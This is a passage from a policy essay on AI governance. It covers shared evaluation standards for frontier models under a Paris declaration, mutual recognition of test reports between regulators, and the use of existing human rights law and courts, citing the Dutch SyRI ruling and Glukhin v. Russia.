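Governments can agree on how to test AI even when they disagree about what to allow. Costa Rica's technology minister made a proposal along these lines in Geneva, and the Paris declaration goes further. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also plan a public repository that could hold test protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results.

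More than one camp shares this interest. Tanner and colleagues report that an academy linked to the Chinese government used a UN meeting in July to launch an initiative for pooling evaluation methods and benchmarks worldwide.

Mutual recognition would go beyond comparable tests. A regulator in Kenya would accept a report from an approved laboratory in Singapore without repeating the test, but would still decide for itself what result was good enough. The EU and the United States do something similar when they rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, although their drug laws differ. The Paris declaration does not provide for mutual recognition. It also sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc notes, so one government could ban a model and another could approve it based on the same test result.

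Individuals would benefit if the tests measured something that affects them, such as whether a model reveals private information in their language. Tests for discrimination are harder to share. Different groups face discrimination in Nairobi and Singapore, so a credit-scoring tool could treat applicants fairly in one city and badly in the other. Kenya's regulator could accept the Singapore report on security and accuracy, but it would need local data to check for bias.

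The main danger is forum shopping by developers, who would take their models to the most lenient laboratory. Governments could limit this by publishing every result in the same format and withdrawing approval from laboratories whose findings others can't reproduce. They would also need evaluators independent enough to give a developer bad results. Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion whose participants broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes, and more data on how systems behave in real use.

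### Existing human rights law

The other proposals would give individuals few claims they could take to court. Older human rights treaties already give people such claims in many countries, without governments having to negotiate anything new. According to Tanner and colleagues, the first co-chairs of the UN's Dialogue similarly held that success depends on putting human rights into practice and that new declarations alone won't achieve it. Stronger use of courts would be one way to put those rights into practice.

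These treaties also show that wide membership, binding duties and human rights can be combined, at least formally. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers privacy and discrimination, binds more than 170 states, including the United States. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. But governments gave up enforcement. The committee that supervises the covenant can't force them to follow its findings.

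National and regional courts can do more. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups sued, and in 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind it. The court applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950 and does not mention computers. It found that the legislation violated the right to private life because SyRI was too opaque and too hard to check.

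This proposal would do the most for individual rights. It also answers an objection to the EU AI Act that Crum cites from Almada and Radu. They argue that product safety law is too limited a model for protecting fundamental rights, so copying the Act could spread a method that fails to protect them. Human rights treaties bind states, though, so a person refused a loan by a private bank would have a harder case than the Dutch groups did. That person would have to rely on national law or argue that the government had failed to protect them from the bank.

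This approach has limited reach. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over its use of facial recognition to identify and find a peaceful protester who had travelled on the Moscow metro. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, and it refuses to comply with such rulings. No international human rights court can issue a binding judgment on an individual's complaint against the United States or China.

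A court can affect an American company without having power over the US government. If a Dutch court strikes down a public system, the supplier loses the contract wherever it is based, and lawyers in all 46 Council of Europe member states can use rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in their own cases. The cost of going to court is harder to overcome. It took a coalition of organisations to defeat SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud detection system, and few people who are refused a loan can find a coalition to take up their case.
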